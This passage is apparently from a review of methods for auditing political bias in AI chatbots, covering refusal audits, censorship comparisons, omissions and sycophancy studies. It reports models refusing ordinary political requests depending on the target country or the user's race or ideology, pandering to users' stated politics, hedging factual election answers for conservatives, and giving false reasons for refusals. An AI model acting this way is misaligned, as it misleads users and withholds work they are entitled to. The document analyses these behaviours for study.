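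Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced, but they are balanced in different ways. Gemini nearly always gave both sides. Grok did so in barely a quarter of its answers, less often than Claude or Arya, the chatbot of the right-wing platform Gab. Grok looks balanced overall because its left-wing answers on some questions offset its right-wing answers on others, so someone who asks it one question is still quite likely to get a one-sided answer.

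According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the *Post* limited answers to 30 words and used the models through their APIs, without personalisation. Thirty words leave room for perhaps two short arguments, so the test shows which argument a model gives when it can't include everything. An ordinary ChatGPT answer is much longer and might well have included the other side further down. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure what share of ChatGPT's everyday political answers are one-sided.

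Even so, the *Post*'s test showed a difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that the paired requests missed. In the audit by Phan and colleagues, the two models scored almost the same, with 90% and 91% for even-handedness and 38.0% and 40.5% for rhetoric. The most likely reason the results differ is that the *Post* asked open questions and let the models choose which side to present, while the paired requests told them which side to take. Open questions are better for studying defaults, though it would be better to ask them without the word limit.

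A drawback of counting sides is that a one-sided answer may sometimes be the accurate one. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. When the *Post* asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that expansion could strengthen the economy. Under the *Post*'s scoring, that answer counts as presenting both sides.

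## Audits of refusals and omissions

Developers' bias tests often include a refusal rate, which doesn't show why the assistant refused. An assistant that won't write a speech in favour of legalising cannabis might be following a rule against promoting drugs, or it might avoid drug policy altogether, and it could use the same words in either case. To tell whether an assistant is refusing for safety or suppressing a topic, auditors change one part of the situation and check whether it still refuses.

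Auditors first need to decide what counts as a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify replies by what they deliver, because a model may announce a refusal and then do the task, or appear to help but deliver something else. They record the stated reason separately: none, inability, company policy or ethics. When they used GPT-5.5 as the grader, it agreed with people in 95 of 100 cases on whether a reply complied, but only 81% of the time on whether a refusal nudged the user towards a morally better request. Their prompts were harmful rather than political, but a model grading political answers would probably also be better at spotting refusals than moralising.

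### Stripping a request down to its topic

An assistant that refuses a request because answering could cause harm should still be willing to discuss the subject. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu et al., 2025) tests this idea with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half based on tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld and half adapted from prompts that are sensitive in China. GPT-4o extracted the topic of each prompt and put it into the template "Can you answer questions about [topic]?"

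The test compares two rates. Rr is the share of the original, pointed requests that the model refuses, and Rc is the share of topic questions that it refuses. Yadav and colleagues treat the second kind of refusal as censorship. They define a model's *susceptibility* as

> S = 1 − Rc / Rr

If a model refuses 40% of the pointed requests and 10% of the topic questions, then S = 1 − 0.10/0.40 = 0.75. Reducing the requests to their topics removes three-quarters of the refusals, and the remaining quarter looks like avoidance of the topic itself.

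The table gives the results for four of the seven models that Yadav and colleagues tested, all of them now old. Their study counts only complete refusals. The last column shows S recalculated from their data with partial refusals included, meaning replies in which the model distances itself from the request but still gives some help.

| Model | Pointed requests refused | Topic questions refused | S | S with partial refusals |
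|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 25.8% | 11.8% | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of DeepSeek's refusals are associated with censorship, but an S of 0.54 suggests the opposite, because it means that slightly more than half of the refusals went away. The ranking also depends on the definition of a refusal. Llama 3.3 70B looks much better than DeepSeek when only complete refusals count, and somewhat worse when partial ones count too. Yadav and colleagues also single out a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, for censorship, but 87% of its replies to the topic questions were irrelevant or nonsensical, so its score is based on the other 13%.

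A more basic weakness of the template is that the assistant can reply "Of course, what would you like to know?" and then refuse the next question. An auditor would learn more by asking a real question about the topic, such as "What are the main arguments about legalising cannabis?"

The test also misses suppression of a single viewpoint. Suppose an assistant writes speeches against cannabis legalisation, refuses to write speeches for it, and answers questions about cannabis law. When the auditor reduces the refused requests to their topic, the assistant answers them all, so S is 1, the best possible score. Matched prompts requesting a speech for each side would reveal the problem.

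Sometimes the extracted topic still contains whatever made the request sensitive. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, refused to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle to strengthen Taiwan's claim to sovereignty. It also refused to help with the extracted topic, diplomatic strategies for Taiwan's international recognition, which is hardly more neutral. A comparison with France is more informative. The same model explained how France could challenge the EU's authority to strengthen its own sovereignty, so it probably wasn't refusing to discuss sovereignty disputes in general.

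Yadav and colleagues also used a mathematical technique to delete the information that two small models use to tell political prompts from other sensitive ones. Llama 3.1 8B then refused 15% of the original requests, down from 63%. This might mean that politics, rather than harm, had triggered most of the refusals. However, the same procedure made Llama Guard 3, a model that screens prompts for safety, fail on every prompt, so some of the drop in refusals may reflect damage to Llama 3.1 8B.

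### The same questions for Chinese and foreign models

Researchers can also look for suppression by comparing models whose developers face different laws. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and has prohibited content that harms the nation's image. Developers must also pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public. If these rules affect answers, Chinese models should refuse more often than foreign ones on topics the government censors, but about as often on other topics.

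Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models dating from 2023 and 2025, asking each question about 100 times. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the Chinese government had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

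The gap between Chinese and American models might also arise because Chinese developers have less computing power, different customers or different training data. To test these explanations, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics such as regulations and well-known leaders, where the government allows some public discussion. The gap was much smaller on these. A general difference in quality or caution should have affected both sets.

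This control doesn't fully rule out gaps in training data as a cause of refusals. Pan and Xu checked that information on the less sensitive topics was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. But a Chinese model has probably seen plenty of training material on any topic that Baidu covers well, and it might refuse questions about a censored protest because it has never read about it. Their list of phrases that mark a refusal includes the Chinese for "I don't know", so a model that admitted this could be counted as refusing.

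The Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If gaps in Chinese-language text were the main cause of the refusals, the drop in English should have been far larger. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor but say their study doesn't prove it. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which fits their explanation, but its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

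Some models omitted or misstated information without refusing to answer. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model responded that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and did not mention the Great Firewall. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed both answers. The false description of Liu could be an attempt to hide who he was or an ordinary mistake by a model that had little information about him.

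### Asking one model to criticise different governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares countries by changing the government that each request is about. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. Five of the places it chose actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board sent every request in English from an Australian internet address and collected 13,524 replies.

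| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Satire or arguments endorsing violence | 94% | 92% |

The last row shows models applying a safety rule evenly. They nearly always refused to endorse violence, whether the target was the British or Saudi government. Their willingness to write ordinary criticism, which harms nobody directly, depended much more on the target.

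Individual models varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the requests for critical material about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. Some developers have therefore avoided the gap, although Grok was also more willing than most models to write violent satire.

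Taiwan doesn't fit the legal explanation. It protects free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with China's territorial claims as sensitive. The Board chose only ten places, so one exception like this matters, and the size of the overall effect is uncertain. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places than for permissive ones, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 27.

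The models' own explanations for refusing were little help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, once saying that it couldn't do this for Xi "or any other political leader". But it then wrote all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles. An auditor can check any stated rule by testing another case that the rule should cover.

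Some of the refusals have a reasonable safety rationale. A person caught with a flyer attacking the Saudi crown prince could go to prison, and several models mentioned risks to the people involved. The Board objects that the refusals also affect users in free countries, such as people in Brisbane who want to protest about events in China. But its request for a flyer began "There is a protest in" and named the country, so a model could reasonably assume that someone would hand out the flyer there. The limericks are better evidence of suppression, because the request for them didn't mention a protest. Most models refused limericks less often than flyers, which suggests concern about real protests explains part of the gap.

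A better test would be to request the same protest flyer for Brisbane and for Riyadh. If the model refused only the Riyadh request, it would be responding to the danger of protesting there. Even then, a flyer with a warning about local law might protect the user just as well as a refusal.

The Board also found a case where concern for safety may have changed a political answer. Models giving a yes-or-no opinion were more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest when the government was restrictive. Of the 232 replies that said this about restrictive governments, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such replies about permissive governments. A person can have excellent reasons to protest against a government that jails protesters, so a model that answers "No" because protesting is dangerous turns a safety warning into a defence of the government.

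### Changing only the user

The requests in the country comparisons differ in content, so someone can always argue that one was riskier than another. An auditor can avoid this by keeping the request the same and changing what the user says about themselves. Some personal details should affect the answer. A 14-year-old who asks how to take cannabis should get a different reply from a 40-year-old. But if the detail has nothing to do with the risk, such as the user's race in a question about anarchism, the danger of the request can't explain a change in the refusal rate.

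In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small open models to complete 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. In three versions of each request, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three versions gave no identity and used standard English, African American English or Singaporean English.

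One model, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The other, Gemma-3-12B, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white, though the two versions differed by only one word. Haq and Saldías also found 706 fragments that Gemma completed in some versions and refused in others, and they attribute the difference to the stated race.

The figure of 706 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes differences between dialects and Gemma apparently answered each version only once. If Gemma refused a particular fragment 20% of the time at random, whoever was asking, there would be a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶) of getting at least one completion and one refusal across six versions. Running each version 20 times would show which differences were real. The 7.5-point gap is more convincing because it averages over more than two thousand fragments.

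These were also probably not safety refusals. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals openly declined the request. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to "provide the full prompt", which is understandable when the prompt is half a sentence from Wikipedia. A Black user who has to ask again still gets worse service, but an evaluator shouldn't conclude that the model was protecting anyone or suppressing a topic. Counting only open refusals would have missed the problem, since the version with the white user had the most of those (15).

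### Measuring refusal and slant separately

A single score can mix up a refusal rate with a measure of political slant. In an invented example, two assistants respond to 100 political statements.

| | Declined | Left-leaning answers | Right-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 0 | 54 | 46 |
| Assistant 2 | 90 | 9 | 1 |

Assistant 1 is close to balanced, while Assistant 2 rarely answers but leans heavily to the left when it does. They look equally slanted in a simple total because each gives eight more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

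*Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, offers a way to separate the two traits. Exam boards use it to estimate how able each pupil is and how hard each question is at the same time, so that a correct answer to a hard question counts for more. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, replaced pupils with language models and exam questions with 105 statements about American social and economic policy. In the first stage, they estimated each model's tendency to avoid taking a position:

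> probability of avoiding = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to avoid statements, β is the value of θ at which a model avoids this statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates cautious models from outspoken ones. The paper's version of the formula has a minus sign where the standard one has a plus. For example, if θ = 1 and α = 2, the model would avoid a statement about abortion with β = 0 88% of the time, and a statement about taxes with β = 2 12% of the time. The method can therefore distinguish a model that avoids nearly everything from one that avoids only the most sensitive statements.

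The second stage ignores the avoided statements and estimates which way the remaining answers lean. Another language model sorts these answers into four levels, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the method doesn't assume that the steps between levels are equal. It gives more weight to statements that better distinguish left-wing models from right-wing ones. To identify these statements, Wachter and colleagues trained left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model.

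The ordinary version of GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time, and the ordinary version of Llama did so 55.02% of the time. The deliberately partisan versions did so between 0.4% and 12.6% of the time. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are less ideological than earlier studies claimed, because those studies often forced the models to choose an answer.

That conclusion goes further than the results allow. GPT-3.5 took a position in only about 820 of its 11,025 replies, which left little from which to estimate its slant. More importantly, an assistant can favour one side without stating a position. Answer A puts the health risks first and heavily hedges the case for legalisation, but never says whether cannabis should be legal. This method could classify it as avoidance and never examine its slant.

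Refusals can also be slanted. If an assistant discusses left-wing statements but declines to discuss right-wing ones, that difference is part of its slant, and an analysis of only the statements it answered would miss it. An auditor could check for this by comparing β for left-wing and right-wing statements. Wachter and colleagues call their work a pilot study, and both of their models are far behind current assistants, so the method is more useful than the results.

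### Refusals that change from week to week

Most audits test a model once, but developers can change its behaviour without telling anyone. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system built to detect such changes. Every two weeks, it starts a new round of asking each model to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, beginning each request with "repeat after me". A public website shows how often each model refuses.

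In September 2025, overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on topics that are sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. AI Watchman also detected two changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusals of pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill targeting suppliers of abortion pills.

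Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about the causes. The numbers are also small, since the 20% for abortion represents two pages, "Medical abortion" and "History of abortion". GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion had also risen. Because models sometimes respond differently to the same request, the team ran some of the pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Page | Refusals in the regular test | Open refusals in 100 repeats |
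|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused before | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

The repeats show that GPT-4.1 really was refusing pages about abortion, including one that the regular test had missed. They are weaker evidence of a change, because nobody had run the same pages 100 times in August. A monitoring system that repeated each request even five times per round would produce fewer false alarms.

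GPT-5's stated reason for refusing the two abortion pages was that they contained medical instructions, doses or potentially dangerous details of procedures. This safety reason is plausible, and an auditor could test it by resubmitting the pages without the doses and procedures. The explanation would be much more credible if the refusals stopped, while continued refusals would suggest that the model avoids abortion as a topic. Checking a stated reason against a model's behavior can also show that the reason is false. GPT-4.1's stated reason for 69.8% of its refusals was the length of the page. These included its refusal of a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, but in the same data the model repeated pages longer than that one more than 380 times.

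However, users rarely ask a model to copy out an encyclopedia page. A model that won't repeat the "Medical abortion" page word for word might still explain the subject well when asked about it. AI Watchman is most useful for helping researchers decide where to look, and they then need to ask the kind of questions that users ask.

### What an answer leaves out

An auditor can see a refusal in the text, but to find an omission, they need a list of what the answer should have contained. On a contested question, people may disagree about that list as much as they do about the question.

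In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both open refusals, which they call *hard censorship*, and the omission or playing down of important points, which they call *soft censorship*. They don't assume that either is deliberate. They analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations.

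The paper divides refusals into three types: error messages, identical stock replies to many different questions, and refusals in varied wording. The first two probably come from a separate filter, and the third probably comes from the model's training. About 3.3% of the replies were refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about Russian figures, and DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. A version of Google's Gemini with its standard safety filters on refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Not all of the counted refusals were real. For example, the grader counted Gemini's reply that there were two famous people called Michael Collins as a refusal.

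Noels and colleagues looked for omissions using three reference lists: the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a list of crimes under international law, such as genocide and war crimes. For each item, an LLM grader recorded whether a reply described the person as having advanced it, harmed it, both or neither. The researchers treated an accusation or point of praise as expected if at least 80% of the models that described the person mentioned it, and they classed any model's omission of it as soft censorship.

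In English, for example, this method identified 310 people from developed countries outside the United States for whom an answer was expected to mention an accusation of a crime. GPT-4o left out the accusation for 9% of them. Wenxiaoyan, the assistant of the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information about them, so counting only refusals would have made it look unusually open.

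The reference lists set out the kinds of facts the grader should look for, but whether a fact is expected in an answer depends on how many models mention it. Three of the 14 models were Chinese. If all 14 described a Chinese leader and only the three Chinese models left out an accusation, 11 of 14, or 78.6%, would mention it. That is below the 80% threshold, so the accusation would not count as expected and no omission would be recorded. The method is better at detecting an omission by one model than an omission shared by several, and it can't detect anything that all the models leave out.

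Lowering the threshold would catch more omissions but would also penalise models for leaving out minor or disputed points. There were also few cases, since only 9 of the 57 Chinese figures had an expected accusation or point of praise on the crimes list. Noels and colleagues add that most of their models are Western, so the method may exaggerate omissions by non-Western models.

Differences in answer length also make omission rates harder to compare. Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT had some of the highest omission rates, and they also gave shorter answers on average. A 100-word biography has to leave out more than a 400-word one, and the omissions may not favour anyone. An auditor could ask every model for the same number of words, or check whether short answers omit praise and accusations at the same rate.

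Agreement among models would be a poor guide to which arguments a reply about cannabis legalisation should include, because assistants trained on similar text with similar safety rules might all leave out the argument about criminal records. An auditor could instead ask supporters and opponents to list, before seeing any answers, the arguments a 200-word reply should include. Both groups would probably list the effect of a criminal record, but they might well disagree about including racial differences in arrests or the claim that legal cannabis leads people to harder drugs. The auditor could score the answers against each side's list and against a third list of only the arguments both sides named. If an assistant scored badly on all three, the choice of list would be unlikely to explain the result.

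## Answers that change with who is asking

Most audits put a question to a model without any clue about who is asking, and treat the answer as the assistant's default. That is reasonable only if other people would get much the same answer. If a supporter and an opponent of legalising cannabis both ask "Should cannabis be legal?" and each gets an answer that leans their own way, the assistant's default is to adjust to the user. An auditor who asks only once, without giving any clue about who they are, won't notice this. The wording of a question can also slant the answer, so someone who asks about "the war on drugs" may get a different answer from someone who asks about "drug enforcement".

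### Who the model thinks is asking

Survey researchers have long known that people adjust their answers depending on who is interviewing them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether language models do the same. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, three sets of questions that auditors often use: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a 25-question political quiz from the Pew Research Center, and 1,540 multiple-choice questions from Pew's opinion surveys. Because Pew publishes how Democrats and Republicans answered its surveys, the researchers could check which party each model's answers were closer to.

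All six models leaned left on all three. Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the test, the quiz and the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, adding a sentence about the asker but keeping the questions and answer options the same. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another said "progressive Democrat" instead.

| Stated asker | Share of the 500 survey questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
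|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction moved all six models from the Democratic side to the Republican side on most questions. Törnberg and Schimmel measured the distance between a model's answers and each party's, and report that this shift was eight times as large as the one in the other direction. The difference is smaller in percentage points, with shifts of 28 to 62 points to the right and 10 to 17 points to the left. Some of the difference must arise because a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left.

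Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models were already tailoring their answers to a left-leaning asker, even when the prompt didn't say who was asking. When asked which option the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time when the asker wasn't described, compared with 87% for a progressive Democrat and 19% for a conservative Republican. When asked to describe the likely asker, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format. If Törnberg and Schimmel are right, part of the left-leaning result in many audits comes from the models tailoring their answers to the presumed auditor.

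The experiment gives good evidence that models accommodate the asker, but weaker evidence that this explains why they lean left by default. If they lean left to please an academic, they should do so much less when someone else asks. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this on 30 questions, introducing the asker as an ordinary American, a retiree or a student doing civics homework. The ordinary American and the retiree moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican did, and the student didn't move them at all. The models' descriptions also put the usual asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. Perhaps a model that thinks an answer is correct also expects the asker to want it. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean is real and don't claim it would disappear with a neutral prompt.

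The introduction is ambiguous too, because a model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers concede that this probably accounts for some of the effect. They also tested an introduction that is harder to misread, in which the asker is a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The answers still moved to the right, but by less.

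### Terms, premises and biographies

Users often reveal their politics without naming a party. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They varied the questions in three ways:

- **Terminology:** asking the same question about "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants".
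- **Premises:** mentioning, for example, either the pressure that immigration puts on public services or its contribution to economic growth.
- **Biographies:** putting one of 2,700 invented user profiles before an unchanged survey question. The profiles combined political ideology, race, gender, age and education.

Opposing terms moved the answers an average of 0.74 points apart on a five-point scale of political stance, and opposing premises moved them 1.14 points apart. Changing the terms alone reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models that anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three commercial models.

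Most of these reversals happened when the model had to pick from a list of options. When the commercial models could answer in their own words, the reversal rate was 1.2%, although one of the three LLM graders put it at 11.3%. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

The effect of premises is harder to interpret. A model can agree, without contradicting itself, that immigration strains hospitals and that it helps the economy, but the multiple-choice scoring counts those answers as leaning in opposite directions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their test measures agreement with different statements, not purely a change of position. A user who asks whether cannabis should be legal "given the risk of psychosis" has also made psychosis relevant, so a longer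 discussion of it isn't necessarily pandering.

Biographies had a large effect only when they stated the user's ideology. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education made much less difference. La Banca (2026) reports that researchers at Brazil's State University of Campinas also found that models tend to mirror the political views a user declares, so the pattern isn't limited to English-speaking countries.

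Some models also refused more often when the user was conservative, even though the question was the same.

| Model | Refusals, liberal user | Refusals, neutral user | Refusals, conservative user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |

As in the earlier test that varied the user's race, the danger of the topic can't explain these differences. But here the models were refusing to rate a political position rather than to provide information. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the time on abortion, and declining to give an opinion is roughly what Anthropic says it wants. The problem is that how often Claude refused depended on the user. It refused both liberals and conservatives more often than neutral users, so a mention of politics may have made it more cautious in general, and even more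 so with conservatives.

### Slant in the auditor's own wording

Auditors often produce thousands of prompts by inserting topics into templates such as "What is your opinion on X?" *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared 2,700 such prompts with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to resemble messages from real users. Both sets covered the same six topics, including climate change, immigration and the war in Ukraine. GPT-5.4 mini answered the prompts, and three LLM graders scored each answer from −2 (favoring one side) to +2 (favoring the other).

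For prompts meant to be neutral, answers to the templates were on average 0.48 points from the midpoint, compared with 0.07 for the generated prompts. On neutral requests for information about climate change, answers to the templates averaged −1.63, close to the maximum score for climate urgency, while answers to the generated prompts averaged −0.39. Chalkidis inserted the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model seems to have treated as implying that the problem is serious. "The Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" likewise produced answers that favoured Ukraine. These two topics accounted for 85% of the difference between the methods. On neutral questions about adopting AI, the methods gave nearly the same results.

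An auditor who used only the templates would have blamed the model for a leaning that came largely from the prompts. The generated prompts may instead understate the model's leaning, because Claude wrote the neutral ones to sound even-handed, and such questions may invite even-handed answers. They are probably still closer than the templates to what users experience. When people ranked prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them, they put real prompts first 39% of the time, generated ones 36%, and templates 25%.

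Chalkidis disagrees with Törnberg and Schimmel about which users a model accommodates most. In Chalkidis's test, GPT-5.4 mini mostly accommodated users who leaned the way it already did. Outside writing tasks, it moved 0.78 to 1.62 points towards users who favoured more immigration, but stayed close to neutral with those who wanted less. Törnberg and Schimmel found much more movement against the models' usual leaning.

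Differences in method could explain this. Törnberg and Schimmel made models choose between fixed options, started from answers already well to the left, and stated the user's party outright. Chalkidis let the model write freely, started near the midpoint in most cases, and only implied the user's view. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that accommodation is equally strong on both sides, or that one study has established which side gets more.

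### Simulated partisans

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users who never stated their ideology. A DeepSeek model played five characters, from the far left to the far right, who argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. Each character used three tones, with 100 repetitions of each combination. According to the abstract, the chatbots came round to the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

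That figure probably overstates the pandering. The simulated user ended the chat when it decided it had won the argument. Some of its positions were also easy to accept. The far-right character believed that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal believed that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot could agree with both without changing its views to suit anyone.

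The factual questions the researchers asked after these conversations are better evidence, because the wording was the same for every character. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave the far-right characters a clear "no" about 60–70% of the time, compared with over 85% for centrists and liberals. Its hedged answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before mentioning the lack of evidence. But when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, whatever the character's politics. Its explanation of the main cause of global warming didn't vary with politics either.

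Hedging the election answer only for conservatives misleads them about how strong the evidence is and has no obvious safety purpose. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the vaccine answers stayed consistent partly because companies have strong reasons to avoid medical misinformation. If so, a safety-motivated default made the answers depend less on the user's politics, and a developer who removed it to reduce slant could increase slant instead.

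Bisbee and colleagues treat their estimates as upper bounds because their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most real people do.

### From election questionnaires to real accounts

The largest early audit of election answers took place during the 2024 American presidential campaign. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) queried 12 models almost every day from July to November. They used 573 questions in 22 variations, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". They collected over 16 million answers, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

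Every model in the study changed its answers to some extent when users described themselves. When asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a Democrat and a Republican similar content but changed the order, emphasis and wording. It told the Democrat that Republicans often prioritise "market-based solutions and individual choice", whereas the Republican's answer put reducing government involvement and lowering costs first. The study mainly measured the similarity between texts, so it shows how much answers changed but not which side they favoured. Developers have since replaced these models.

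Cen and colleagues also queried the models through software instead of the apps that most people use. ChatGPT can draw on a memory of a user's earlier conversations, so it may have a good idea of their politics before they ask about an election. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested the effect of this memory using people's own accounts. Their *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

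Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, a browser extension sent ChatGPT a set of questions from each participant's account. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants told the researchers their party beforehand, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT.

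Two LLM graders, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without access to the memory setting. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers measured ordinary variation as the difference between two memory-off answers. The difference between a memory-on and a memory-off answer was larger by 0.12 standard deviations (p < .001), or about 0.1 points on the graders' scale.

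With memory on, answers also moved towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (p < .05). If the shift was equally large for both parties, memory widened the gap between the answers Democrats and Republicans received by about 0.2 standard deviations, or less than a fifth of a point.

Graders found that ChatGPT explicitly recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so an audit that looked only for endorsements would have missed the slant. CITP found no substantial differences in tone or sources and thinks the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the results, in which answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

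This effect is far smaller than in the experiments with declared or simulated partisans, which suggests that those experiments are a poor guide to the size of the problem in everyday use. But CITP's design could understate the effect. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's name, general location and usage data, so the baseline wasn't completely impersonal. Participants also all sent questions written by the researchers, so the study didn't measure any effect of the words and premises that partisans would have chosen themselves.

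The tilt is small, but it conflicts with OpenAI's rule against its models adopting a political perspective based on a guess that the user would like it.

### A slant that the average hides

A fixed slant pushes all users the same way, while sycophancy leaves their views further apart than an assistant that gives everyone the same answer would. In this invented example, two supporters and two opponents of legalising cannabis rate their support from 0 to 100 before and after using an assistant.

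| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Average | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| After a fixed slant against legalisation | 75 | 55 | 35 | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| After sycophancy | 85 | 65 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| After both | 80 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 50 |

The sycophantic assistant changed everyone's opinion by five points, but the average stayed at 50. When the assistant has both faults, they cancel out for Ana and Ben but add up for Cara and Dev. If Ana judged the assistant by whether her own opinion changed, she would think it was harmless.

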